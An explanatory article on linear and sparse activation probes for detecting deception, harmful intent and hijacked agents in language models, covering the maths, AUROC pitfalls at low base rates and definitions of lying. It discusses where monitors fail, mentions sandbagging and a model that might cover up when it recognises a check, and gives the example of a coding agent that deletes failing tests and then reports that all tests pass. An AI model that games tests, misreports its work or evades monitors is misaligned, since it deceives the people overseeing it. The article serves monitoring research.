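# Linear probes for deception, exfiltration and threat severity in language models

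## What a linear probe is and how its score is judged

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a neural network's internal state and returns a numerical score for how strongly a chosen concept is present. AI safety researchers train probes on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to detect things that may not be apparent from the text. Typical targets are deception, exfiltration (moving data, or the model itself, out of a system without permission) and the severity of a threat described in a message.

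Probes appeal to companies largely because they are cheap to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a language model already computes its internal state when it processes text, so the only extra expense is the probe's arithmetic. Having a second, equally capable language model read every conversation could double the cost. The group works at Google DeepMind, and its findings shaped the probes that Google runs on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

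The arithmetic of a linear probe fits on one line, but it is harder to say what a high score means and whether a probe that does well on a test set would be useful on real traffic.

### From tokens to activations

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, typically a few thousand long. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a series of steps called layers, often several dozen. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

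Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the list for "it" can take in something from the noun that "it" refers to. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the list at each position separately. A survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the update for layer ℓ, with a rescaling step left out, as:

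h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, and the next layer works on the sum. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and each token has its own. After layer 20, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers added, so an early layer's contribution stays available unless a later layer cancels it.

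An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. A text of 1,000 tokens in a 40-layer model therefore yields 40,000 activations in the residual stream alone. Each activation is a point in a space with d dimensions, where d is the length of the vector. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and projecting an activation onto it (multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products) gives one number. Barez and colleagues note that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so a concept may lie along any direction. Most probes therefore combine all d coordinates, though sparse probes use only a few.

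### The probe and its training

The score of a linear probe is

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a vector of d weights and b is a constant. To find w and b, a researcher collects texts with a label y, say 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer. The model itself stays frozen throughout. Only the d + 1 numbers of the probe change.

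The usual method is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when the label is 0. For example, a score of +2 gives p = 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the text was deceptive and 2.13 if it was honest. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss over all the examples. The problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

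A probe may have thousands of weights but perhaps only a few hundred training examples. With more weights than examples, some choice of weights will nearly always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled at random. Researchers therefore penalize large weights and judge the probe only on examples that were not used in training. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026), which applies probes to records of AI agents using software tools, uses such a penalty.

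The name "probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In ResNet-50, an image recognition network, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of test images and a probe on the last block misclassified 31%. The error rate fell almost continuously in between. Language researchers had the idea at about the same time. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces it to two 2015 papers that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

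A still simpler recipe needs no training loop. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract. Suppose that activations have only three coordinates, that deceptive texts average (2, 1, 0) and that honest texts average (0, 1, 2). The difference-of-means direction is then (2, 0, −2), and the midpoint between the two classes is (1, 1, 1). Now take a new activation, (1.5, 3, 0.5). Relative to the midpoint it is (0.5, 2, −0.5), and its projection onto the direction is

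0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0 + (−0.5) × (−2) = +2

The two class averages score +4 and −4 on this scale, so the new text falls on the deceptive side, halfway between the boundary and the typical deceptive example. Its second coordinate is 3, far from the value of 1 that both classes share, but this doesn't affect the score because the direction's second coordinate is zero. A text can therefore be very different from the training data and still get an ordinary score.

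Linear discriminant analysis adjusts the difference of means for how widely each coordinate varies within a class. If the coordinates vary independently, it divides each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's within-class variance, so if the third coordinate above had four times the variance of the others, the direction would become (2, 0, −0.5). Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare layers in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. They estimated a direction at every layer from 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts, kept the layer whose direction best separated another 100 prompts, and then trained an ordinary probe on that layer.

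A trained probe's weights and a difference of means are both lists of d numbers, but they change in opposite ways when a coordinate is rescaled. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this point with a change of coordinates. If an engineer doubled the first coordinate of every activation and halved every later weight that multiplies it, the model's output would stay the same. The first entry of the difference of means would double, from 2 to 4, but a trained probe would need to halve its first weight to keep giving the same scores. The best direction for reading a concept is therefore not necessarily the right one to add to the activations to change behaviour.

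A probe scores individual tokens, but a user usually wants a verdict on a whole text, so the user must also choose which tokens to base it on. Jiao and Anderson try both the last token, whose activation can draw on everything before it, and the average over all tokens. Averaging can hide a short signal. For example, if ten tokens score +4 and the other 990 score −1, the mean is −0.95, and the text is classified as harmless.

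### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for using a weighted sum to detect something as complex as deception is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores a concept as a direction in its activation space. If this holds for a concept, the projection of an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept. Early support came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" gave roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman".

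The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every concept a network uses is represented as a direction, while the weak version holds this for only some concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several counterexamples to the strong version in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The clearest is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, a shape that needs two dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer-based language models, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range.

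By contrast, almost nothing could refute the weak version, which says only that some concepts are linear. Whenever a concept turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose asking instead whether one concept is linear in one model, at one layer, on one dataset.

Their survey also illustrates how much a probe's accuracy depends on naming the concept correctly. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and probed it for the state of the board. Probes for black against white discs were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%, because the model represented the discs relative to the player whose turn it was. A deception probe may likewise perform poorly either because the model has no direction for deception or because the researchers' labels divide the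 cases differently from the way the model does.

### Decoded, represented, used

When a probe does well on new examples, it is tempting to conclude that the model "knows" about the concept. That runs together three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **The concept can be decoded.** Some weighted sum of the activation predicts the label on examples outside the training set.
- **The model represents the concept as such.** The probe's direction responds to the concept itself, and not to something that merely accompanied it in the data.
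- **The model uses the concept.** Later computation depends on what the probe reads, so that changing it would change the output.

A high test score shows that a probe can read a property from the activations, but not that the network learned to represent it. Alain and Bengio trained probes on a handwritten-digit network that had not yet been trained, and its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A common safeguard, which Belinkov describes, is the control task, in which the same kind of probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. The gap between the real score and the control score, called selectivity, indicates how much of the probe's performance comes from the activations rather than from its own capacity to memorise. Linear probes tend to do well on this measure and more flexible ones badly, which is one reason to keep probes simple.

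A model computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure, so they give an ideal observer no information about the outcome beyond what the full input already provides. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows this formally. Real observers, however, can use some forms of information more easily than others. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would warn someone in time to run. A probe is useful when the model has already turned a fact that is hard to extract from the input into one that a weighted sum of activations can extract.

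The second claim fails whenever another property closely tracks the labels. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, such as noun or verb. The probe may score highly because the activations encode which word is present, and most words belong mainly to one category. It would then be detecting words rather than grammatical category. A deception dataset can have the same problem, for instance if every deceptive example comes with an instruction to deceive and no honest example does.

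As for the third claim, a toy case in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows how information can reach the output without affecting the model's answer. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1, and a model gives option zero a score of 0 and option one a score of Z − 2. Option one's score is always below 0, so the model always answers "zero", yet anyone who reads option one's score can recover Z perfectly.

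Jiao and Anderson found something close to this in three working guard models, which are language models that companies place beside an AI system to label content safe or unsafe. They tested the guards on pairs of agent records with identical messages and an identical final action. The records in each pair differed only in the description of the tool that the agent called. One description was missing information, which made the call unsafe. The guards' own output scores ranked the unsafe record higher no more often than chance, but a difference-of-means direction inside the same guards ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. The direction fell back to near chance when the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, so it was not simply detecting the edit.

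Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between a representation that has formed and one that the model uses, and only an intervention on the activations can test for use. Strictly, a monitor needs only the representation to have formed, because an alarm can be right even if it goes off for the wrong reason. Barez and colleagues accordingly approve of probes for early detection and triage, but consider it a misuse to judge a model safe or aligned from probe results. They also warn against concluding from a poor probe that a concept is absent. Whether the model uses the representation still matters in practice, because a probe that detects something that merely accompanies deception works only while the two appear together, which isn't guaranteed in deployment.

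### AUROC, thresholds and rare events

An operator turns a probe's score into an alarm by setting a threshold and flagging every example that scores above it. Recall is the share of true cases that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two deceptive texts score 2 and 0.5, and three honest ones score 1, 0 and −1. The deceptive text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is a sensible measure of whether a concept can be decoded, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study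 of how different kinds of lie show up in activations, uses it for that reason. The paper leaves strict limits on false positives to future work.

AUROC can be badly misleading when a probe is used as an alarm. Suppose that out of 100 honest texts, eight score higher than every deceptive text and the other 92 score lower. Each deceptive text scores higher than 92 of the 100 honest texts, so the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that flags at most 5% of honest texts must leave out at least three of the top eight, which puts it above every deceptive text, so recall is zero.

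Gao tested a probe that had to predict whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions planted in the tool results it read. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them. That zero is uncertain because the sample fell short of the 40 positive cases Gao had set as a minimum. Recall is not always this low when AUROC is high. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 and caught 64% and 72% of cases at thresholds set for the same false-alarm rate. Even so, an operator could not have worked out from AUROC alone that about a third of cases would be missed. Some researchers now also report recall at a fixed low false-positive rate. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) does so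 at 1% on an honesty benchmark.

The other problem is rarity. AUROC, recall and the false-positive rate all stay the same whether deception makes up half of the traffic or a ten-thousandth of it. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, does not. Take a million conversations of which 100 are deceptive, and a probe with 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
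|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.94%. In general, if π is the share of true cases, R the recall and F the false-positive rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be right.

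Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how the rarity of attacks affects the share of alarms that are correct. They tested detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls, but the same formula applies to activation probes. For one detector with an AUROC of 0.879, only 7.6% of alarms were correct when 2% of sessions contained attacks, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. Changing only the mix of harmless sessions, from easy ones to ones that resembled attacks, moved the share of correct alarms between 3.9% and 11.7%. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test examples, so the results would not have shown how many alarms are false when attacks are rare.

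A probe with a precision of 0.94% can still be useful. Deception is 94 times as common among the flagged conversations as in all traffic, and a slower, more expensive check could read only those conversations, which make up about 1% of the traffic but contain 95% of the deception. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on fraud with synthetic voices and video, observes that far more false alarms can be justified when an alarm leads to a callback before a large bank transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It also suggests checking only at high-stakes moments, when true cases are less rare.

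Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. Under a formula that Gao applies, setting a threshold that keeps false alarms under 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. A 1% limit takes 299, and the one-in-10,500 rate mentioned above takes about 31,500. The cases must also resemble the traffic that the probe will monitor. In Gao's agent experiment, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test set. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. At a 5% false-positive rate per check, ten independent checks of one harmless conversation have a 40% chance of raising at least one alarm. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it applies to a token, a reply or a whole conversation.

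## What sparse means in a probe, and whether sparsity helps

Most linear probes are dense, meaning they give some weight to every coordinate of an activation. Researchers hoped that sparse probes, which use only a few coordinates, would be easier to understand and less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

"Sparse" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a result about one may not hold for another. It can mean that the probe puts non-zero weights on only a few neurons, or that the probe reads the output of a sparse autoencoder, where only a few features are active at a time. It can also describe the signal, if evidence of the concept appears at only a few tokens of a long text.

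### Choosing a few neurons

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, passes each number in the result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the output by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for neurons that track recognisable properties of text, such as being in French. They used k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most k non-zero weights. They chose neurons over residual-stream coordinates because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to have their own meaning.

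Finding the best k neurons by trying every combination is rarely possible. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to pick five neurons out of 10,000. A common shortcut is to select first and fit afterwards:

1. Compute the difference of means between the positive and negative examples, which gives one number for each neuron.
2. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences, ignoring the sign.
3. Train an ordinary logistic regression on those k neurons.

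The alternative is to let training do the selecting, by adding an L1 penalty to the loss:

average loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more usual L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so it pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight gets smaller, and few weights reach exactly zero. The L1 penalty pushes with the same force λ however small the weight is, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the average loss at a rate greater than λ. Because the penalty also shrinks the useful weights, researchers often retrain the probe on the neurons with nonzero weights.

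Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found single neurons that were active almost only on French text or on code in the Go programming language. Switching off one French neuron in the smallest model raised its prediction loss on French text by 8%, compared with 0.2% for one neuron in the largest model. Other properties had no dedicated neuron. For example, three neurons in one model responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases, and only their sum picked out the phrase almost perfectly.

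### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to separate them again. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which for an activation h is:

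z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line turns the activation into a much longer list of feature values z, and the function f sets most of them to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation as a sum of the active features' directions. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

so the SAE must reproduce the activation while using few features. This is the same L1 penalty as before, but it now applies to the feature values and not to a probe's weights. Some designs drop the penalty and simply keep the largest values. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained an SAE of this kind on GPT-4o at OpenAI. It had about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active at each token.

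SAE training needs no labels. A researcher needs them only to build a probe, usually by applying the select-then-fit procedure to SAE features instead of neurons. Each feature is a fixed weighted sum of the activation, with low values set to zero. A probe on one feature is therefore close to a linear probe whose direction was set during SAE training, and a probe on k features can only combine k such directions. This restriction helps if the concept lies close to a few of the SAE's directions and hurts otherwise.

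Information can also be sparse over tokens. Tillman and Mossing suspect that in film reviews most of the information about sentiment is at the last token, because probes that read only that token did best. An insult may appear anywhere in a conversation, and max-pooling can catch it by keeping each feature's highest value across the text. Max-pooling helped a lot with SAE features but not with raw activations, whose individual coordinates have no particular meaning.

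### Is the list of features readable?

A probe with eight non-zero weights gives its user eight things to inspect. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an L1 penalty to find neurons that predict when a model will hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer. The probes kept fewer than one neuron in 1,000. On trivia questions put to Gemma-3-27B, the selected neurons predicted hallucinations with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the same number of random neurons.

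A sparse probe may select only some of the neurons that track hallucination. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this on the smaller Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons. Probes with 4 to 10 neurons again detected hallucinations, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.97 depending on the dataset. But 19 of the 22 selected neurons had values that correlated at more than 0.7 with those of a neuron outside the selection. When the researchers resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the average overlap between two selections was only 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 means identical lists. At most a quarter of the selected neurons also ranked at the top in an L2-penalised probe.

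The L1 penalty explains much of this. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is 1 + 0 = 1 if all the weight is on one neuron and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if it is split evenly, so it favors neither. If the neurons differ slightly, a small accident in the data can decide which one keeps a nonzero weight. An L2 penalty is 1² + 0² = 1 in the first case and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 in the second, so it spreads the weight over both. A short list of neurons from an L1 probe is therefore one of many that would work about as well, and an auditor who watched only those neurons would have no reason to think the rest were irrelevant.

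SAE features have the advantage that a language model can describe each one from the texts that activate it. These descriptions have helped find faults in datasets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that a feature for full stops and other punctuation could tell ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop. They could also reach this diagnosis without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it scored highest.

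A clear description is weak evidence that an SAE feature is one of the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values, and compared them with normal SAEs on the same activations. Descriptions of the near-random features predicted when those features would be active with 87% accuracy, against 90% for normal ones. Probes that used the single best feature reached 69% with near-random features and 72% with normal ones. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance. In a test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, all four SAE designs accounted for 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%.

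### SAE probes against ordinary probes

The other argument for sparsity is that a probe limited to a few meaningful features should generalise better than a dense one, because it has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns. If so, SAE probes should do best where data are scarce, labels are unreliable or the test data differ from the training data.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested these conditions on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B. To measure how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available, they picked the method that scored best on validation data for each task, once from five ordinary methods and once from those five plus SAE probes, and compared the two choices on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when SAE probes were available, and average performance fell slightly.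 SAE probes also gave no average gain when the training set was cut to as few as two examples or when one class was as rare as 5%. The same was true when up to half of the labels were flipped, in a test that compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Less sparse SAE probes did better, with scores rising as the probe could use more features and as the SAE kept more features active.

SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks with shifted test data. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, because the feature did not activate on the French phrase. Nothing in its description, "mentions of living rooms", indicated that it would miss the French phrase, so a feature can be readable and relevant but still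 narrower than the concept.

An Anthropic team reported a small advantage for SAE probes in 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the comparison was too easy for the SAE probes. When they let SAE probes use max-pooling while the ordinary probes read only the last token, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes included one that learned which tokens to attend to. They wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong alternative.

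Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a task closer to safety monitoring. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in user prompts. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with unseen jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests involving harmful-looking text, such as an instruction to repeat a passage in capitals.

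The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on ordinary validation data and 0.999 on the shifted set. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the shifted set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team helped locate the loss by training dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activation h. The score fell by only 0.002 on ordinary test data but by 0.048 on the shifted set. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered mainly when the data shifted. This can't be the whole explanation, and Smith and colleagues also consider that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

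The comparison somewhat favored the dense probe. The team had used an SAE feature for question marks to discover that all the questions in an early version of the training data were harmless, and they removed this and similar clues before training. A dense probe trained on the uncleaned data would presumably have learned them. The team still gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed the gap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) measured it on artificial activations, where the correct labels are certain. Ordinary probes for the most common features reached an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88, so noisy labels can't explain the gap. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a new design that clearly beats earlier SAEs on a standard benchmark but improves on them only marginally on Kantamneni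 and colleagues' 113 tasks.

SAE features look better when there are no examples of the harmful class. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that are trained only on safe text and flag anything unusual. Switching one of these detectors from raw activations to SAE features raised its mean AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Ordinary dense probes can't be used here because they need labelled examples of both classes.

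### Prompted probing

Tillman and Mossing's results are more favourable to SAEs. They tested GPT-4o activations on four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, judging film reviews and spotting the model's own wrong answers to factual questions. SAE probes with max-pooling and about 1,000 features generally beat ordinary probes, except on film reviews. For harassment, SAE probes with ten features were competitive when training data were plentiful. However, the ordinary probes read only the last token, and the study did not include probes that learn which tokens to attend to. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that much of the SAE advantage disappeared when they compared against such probes.

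Prompted probing, which does not use an SAE, needed the least training data. The monitor adds a question after the passage, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and the probe reads the activation at the point where the model is about to answer. The question causes the model to gather the relevant information from the whole passage at that point, so the model, rather than the probe, locates signals that are sparse over tokens.

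Prompted probing also generalised better than SAE probes. It matched or beat ordinary last-token probes in all four tests of transfer between English and other languages and between single messages and conversations. SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes in two of them. Combining prompted probing with SAE probes added little, perhaps because both mainly collect information spread across the text.

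Adding a question takes extra computation, since the model must process the passage again with the question attached. Putting the question at the end reduces this, because the model can process the passage once and reuse the result for any number of questions. Reading off the model's preference for "Yes" or "No" is a strong alternative that needs no training data, but with enough labelled examples the probes did better, and much better on wrong factual answers. Tillman and Mossing also point out a risk specific to models that monitor themselves. A deceptive model might recognise the question as a check and cover up, whereas a probe without a prompt gives it no such cue.

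### Does one direction suffice?

A probe can be simple without being sparse, because a single direction in activation space may have thousands of non-zero coordinates. The DeepMind result shows that one such direction can detect harmful intent well. It is less clear whether one direction is enough to detect deception.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* bears on both questions, though by "sparsity" it means something different from a probe with few weights. It compares dense activations with SAE features as inputs, and the probe may use any of the 131,072 features. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. With logistic regression on Gemma-2-27B, the AUROCs were:

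| Test set | Dense activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The type of lie affected the scores much more than the use of SAE features, which made little difference. The gap between types of lie was even larger in a second model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, where a probe two thirds of the way through the layers had an AUROC of 0.84 on the first test set and 0.13 on the last. At 0.13, the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its sign would give 0.87 on the last set but 0.16 on the first, so this direction can't detect lies in both.

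The activations did contain the necessary information, since a probe trained on half of the last test set and tested on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question, reached 0.95. Another direction might still work for every kind of lie, but training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations did not find it, and the mixture was not the best training set for any of the four tests. Moving the probe from one fifth of the way through Mistral to two thirds raised the score on the first test set from 0.76 to 0.84 but lowered it on the third from 0.64 to 0.31.

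If the full activation space gives a probe too many misleading directions, removing most of them before training may help. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on reports that conceal insider trading and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Probes on the full activations scored 0.706 on the insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. About 15 components, chosen using labelled data from the test domains, were enough to raise the scores to 0.929 and 0.832.

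That shows what is possible, but a monitor could not achieve it in practice because it uses labels from the situation the probe is meant to generalise to. A probe restricted to the components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred about as badly as the full one. As a fairer method, the researchers had a language model look at examples for each component and judge which components seemed to express a general contrast. The 19 components it rated highest gave 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

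Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose their few dimensions before looking at any deception dataset. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer ten questions about what to disclose, such as what to include in a project handover, as eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower) and its default assistant. They then averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character. The main direction of variation among these vectors separated the deceptive characters cleanly from the honest ones, and the default assistant fell close to the honest group.

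The researchers then projected the activations from five deception datasets onto the top three directions, so that each response became three numbers, and trained logistic regression probes on those numbers. For most pairs of datasets, these probes did better than probes on raw activations when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Some did worse on new examples from their own training dataset, as one would expect if the discarded dimensions contained clues that worked only in that dataset. The same approach helped with sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and the pattern held in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Both models are small, and the characters were chosen by hand.

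These probes have only three weights and a constant, but each of the three directions draws on every coordinate of the activation. Their advantage comes from having few dimensions to fit, not from using few neurons or features. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses the evidence that deception lies along many directions to argue instead for more flexible probes and more varied training data.

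## Falsehood, lying and deception: what a deception probe is asked to detect

Whether one direction is enough to detect deception depends on what counts as deception. Researchers have trained "truth probes", "lie detectors" and "deception probes" on quite different labels. A probe that perfectly separated true sentences from false ones would still miss a model that misleads its user without saying anything false.

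Pepp, in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems*, quotes a traditional definition on which a speaker lies by saying something they believe is false and intending the hearer to believe it because they said it. The statement does not have to be false, so someone who gives a stranger directions he thinks are wrong has lied even if they turn out to be right. Several philosophers now argue that lying does not require an intention to deceive, according to *Lying and Deception*. Leaving something out is not lying, because lying requires making a statement (*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

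### Four targets and four hard cases

A probe could have any of four targets. A false statement is one that does not match the facts, whatever the speaker thinks. A knowing falsehood is a statement that the model believes to be false, even if it happens to be true. An intent to mislead is the aim of giving someone a false belief, by whatever means. A misleading truth is an accurate statement that leaves the listener with a false belief. Ordinary lies are false, believed false and meant to mislead all at once, so the differences show up only in less typical cases:

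| | Is it false? | Does the model believe it is false? | Does the model intend to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| A lying character's line in a role-play | Yes, within the story | Disputed | Disputed |
| A censored model repeating a false official position | Yes | Only if it has learned the facts | Unclear |
| A technically true evasion | No | No | Yes |

A model whose training data ended in March may be wrong about an event in June. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, would not expect a detector to catch this kind of error, because nothing the model has learned contradicts its answer. Failing to flag the answer is correct for a probe that tracks the model's beliefs but an error for one that tracks truth.

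When a model plays a character who lies, the character means to deceive another character, but the model may not mean to deceive the user. Smith and colleagues compare this to an actor or a novelist, who knowingly says false things to an audience that expects fiction. It is also unclear whose beliefs should count when deciding whether a statement is a lie. When a model plays a conspiracy theorist, for example, the character believes many false things. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a probe's output matches the facts or the character's beliefs in such cases.

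Some models developed in China repeat their government's position on politically sensitive questions, and a single reply isn't enough to tell why. A model trained only on official accounts is making an honest mistake, while one that learned the facts elsewhere and still gives the official answer is stating a knowing falsehood. Even then, it may not be trying to change the user's mind, because training could have taught it to produce the official wording automatically on certain topics.

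Suppose a coding agent deletes two failing tests and reports, "All the tests in the project now pass." The report is evasive, but it is true and the agent believes it, so a perfect probe for knowing falsehoods would give it a low score. One remedy is a follow-up question that turns the evasion into a plain claim. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, suggests asking the model whether it answered everything as the user would expect if they had full information. The researcher writes "yes" as the model's reply and checks whether the probe scores the reply as a lie. Asking only "Was your report true?" would not work, because "yes" would be an honest answer.

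### What the early truth probes labelled

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. They made most of the false ones by replacing a value in a table of facts with one from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small nonlinear classifier on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% with one language model and 83% with another.

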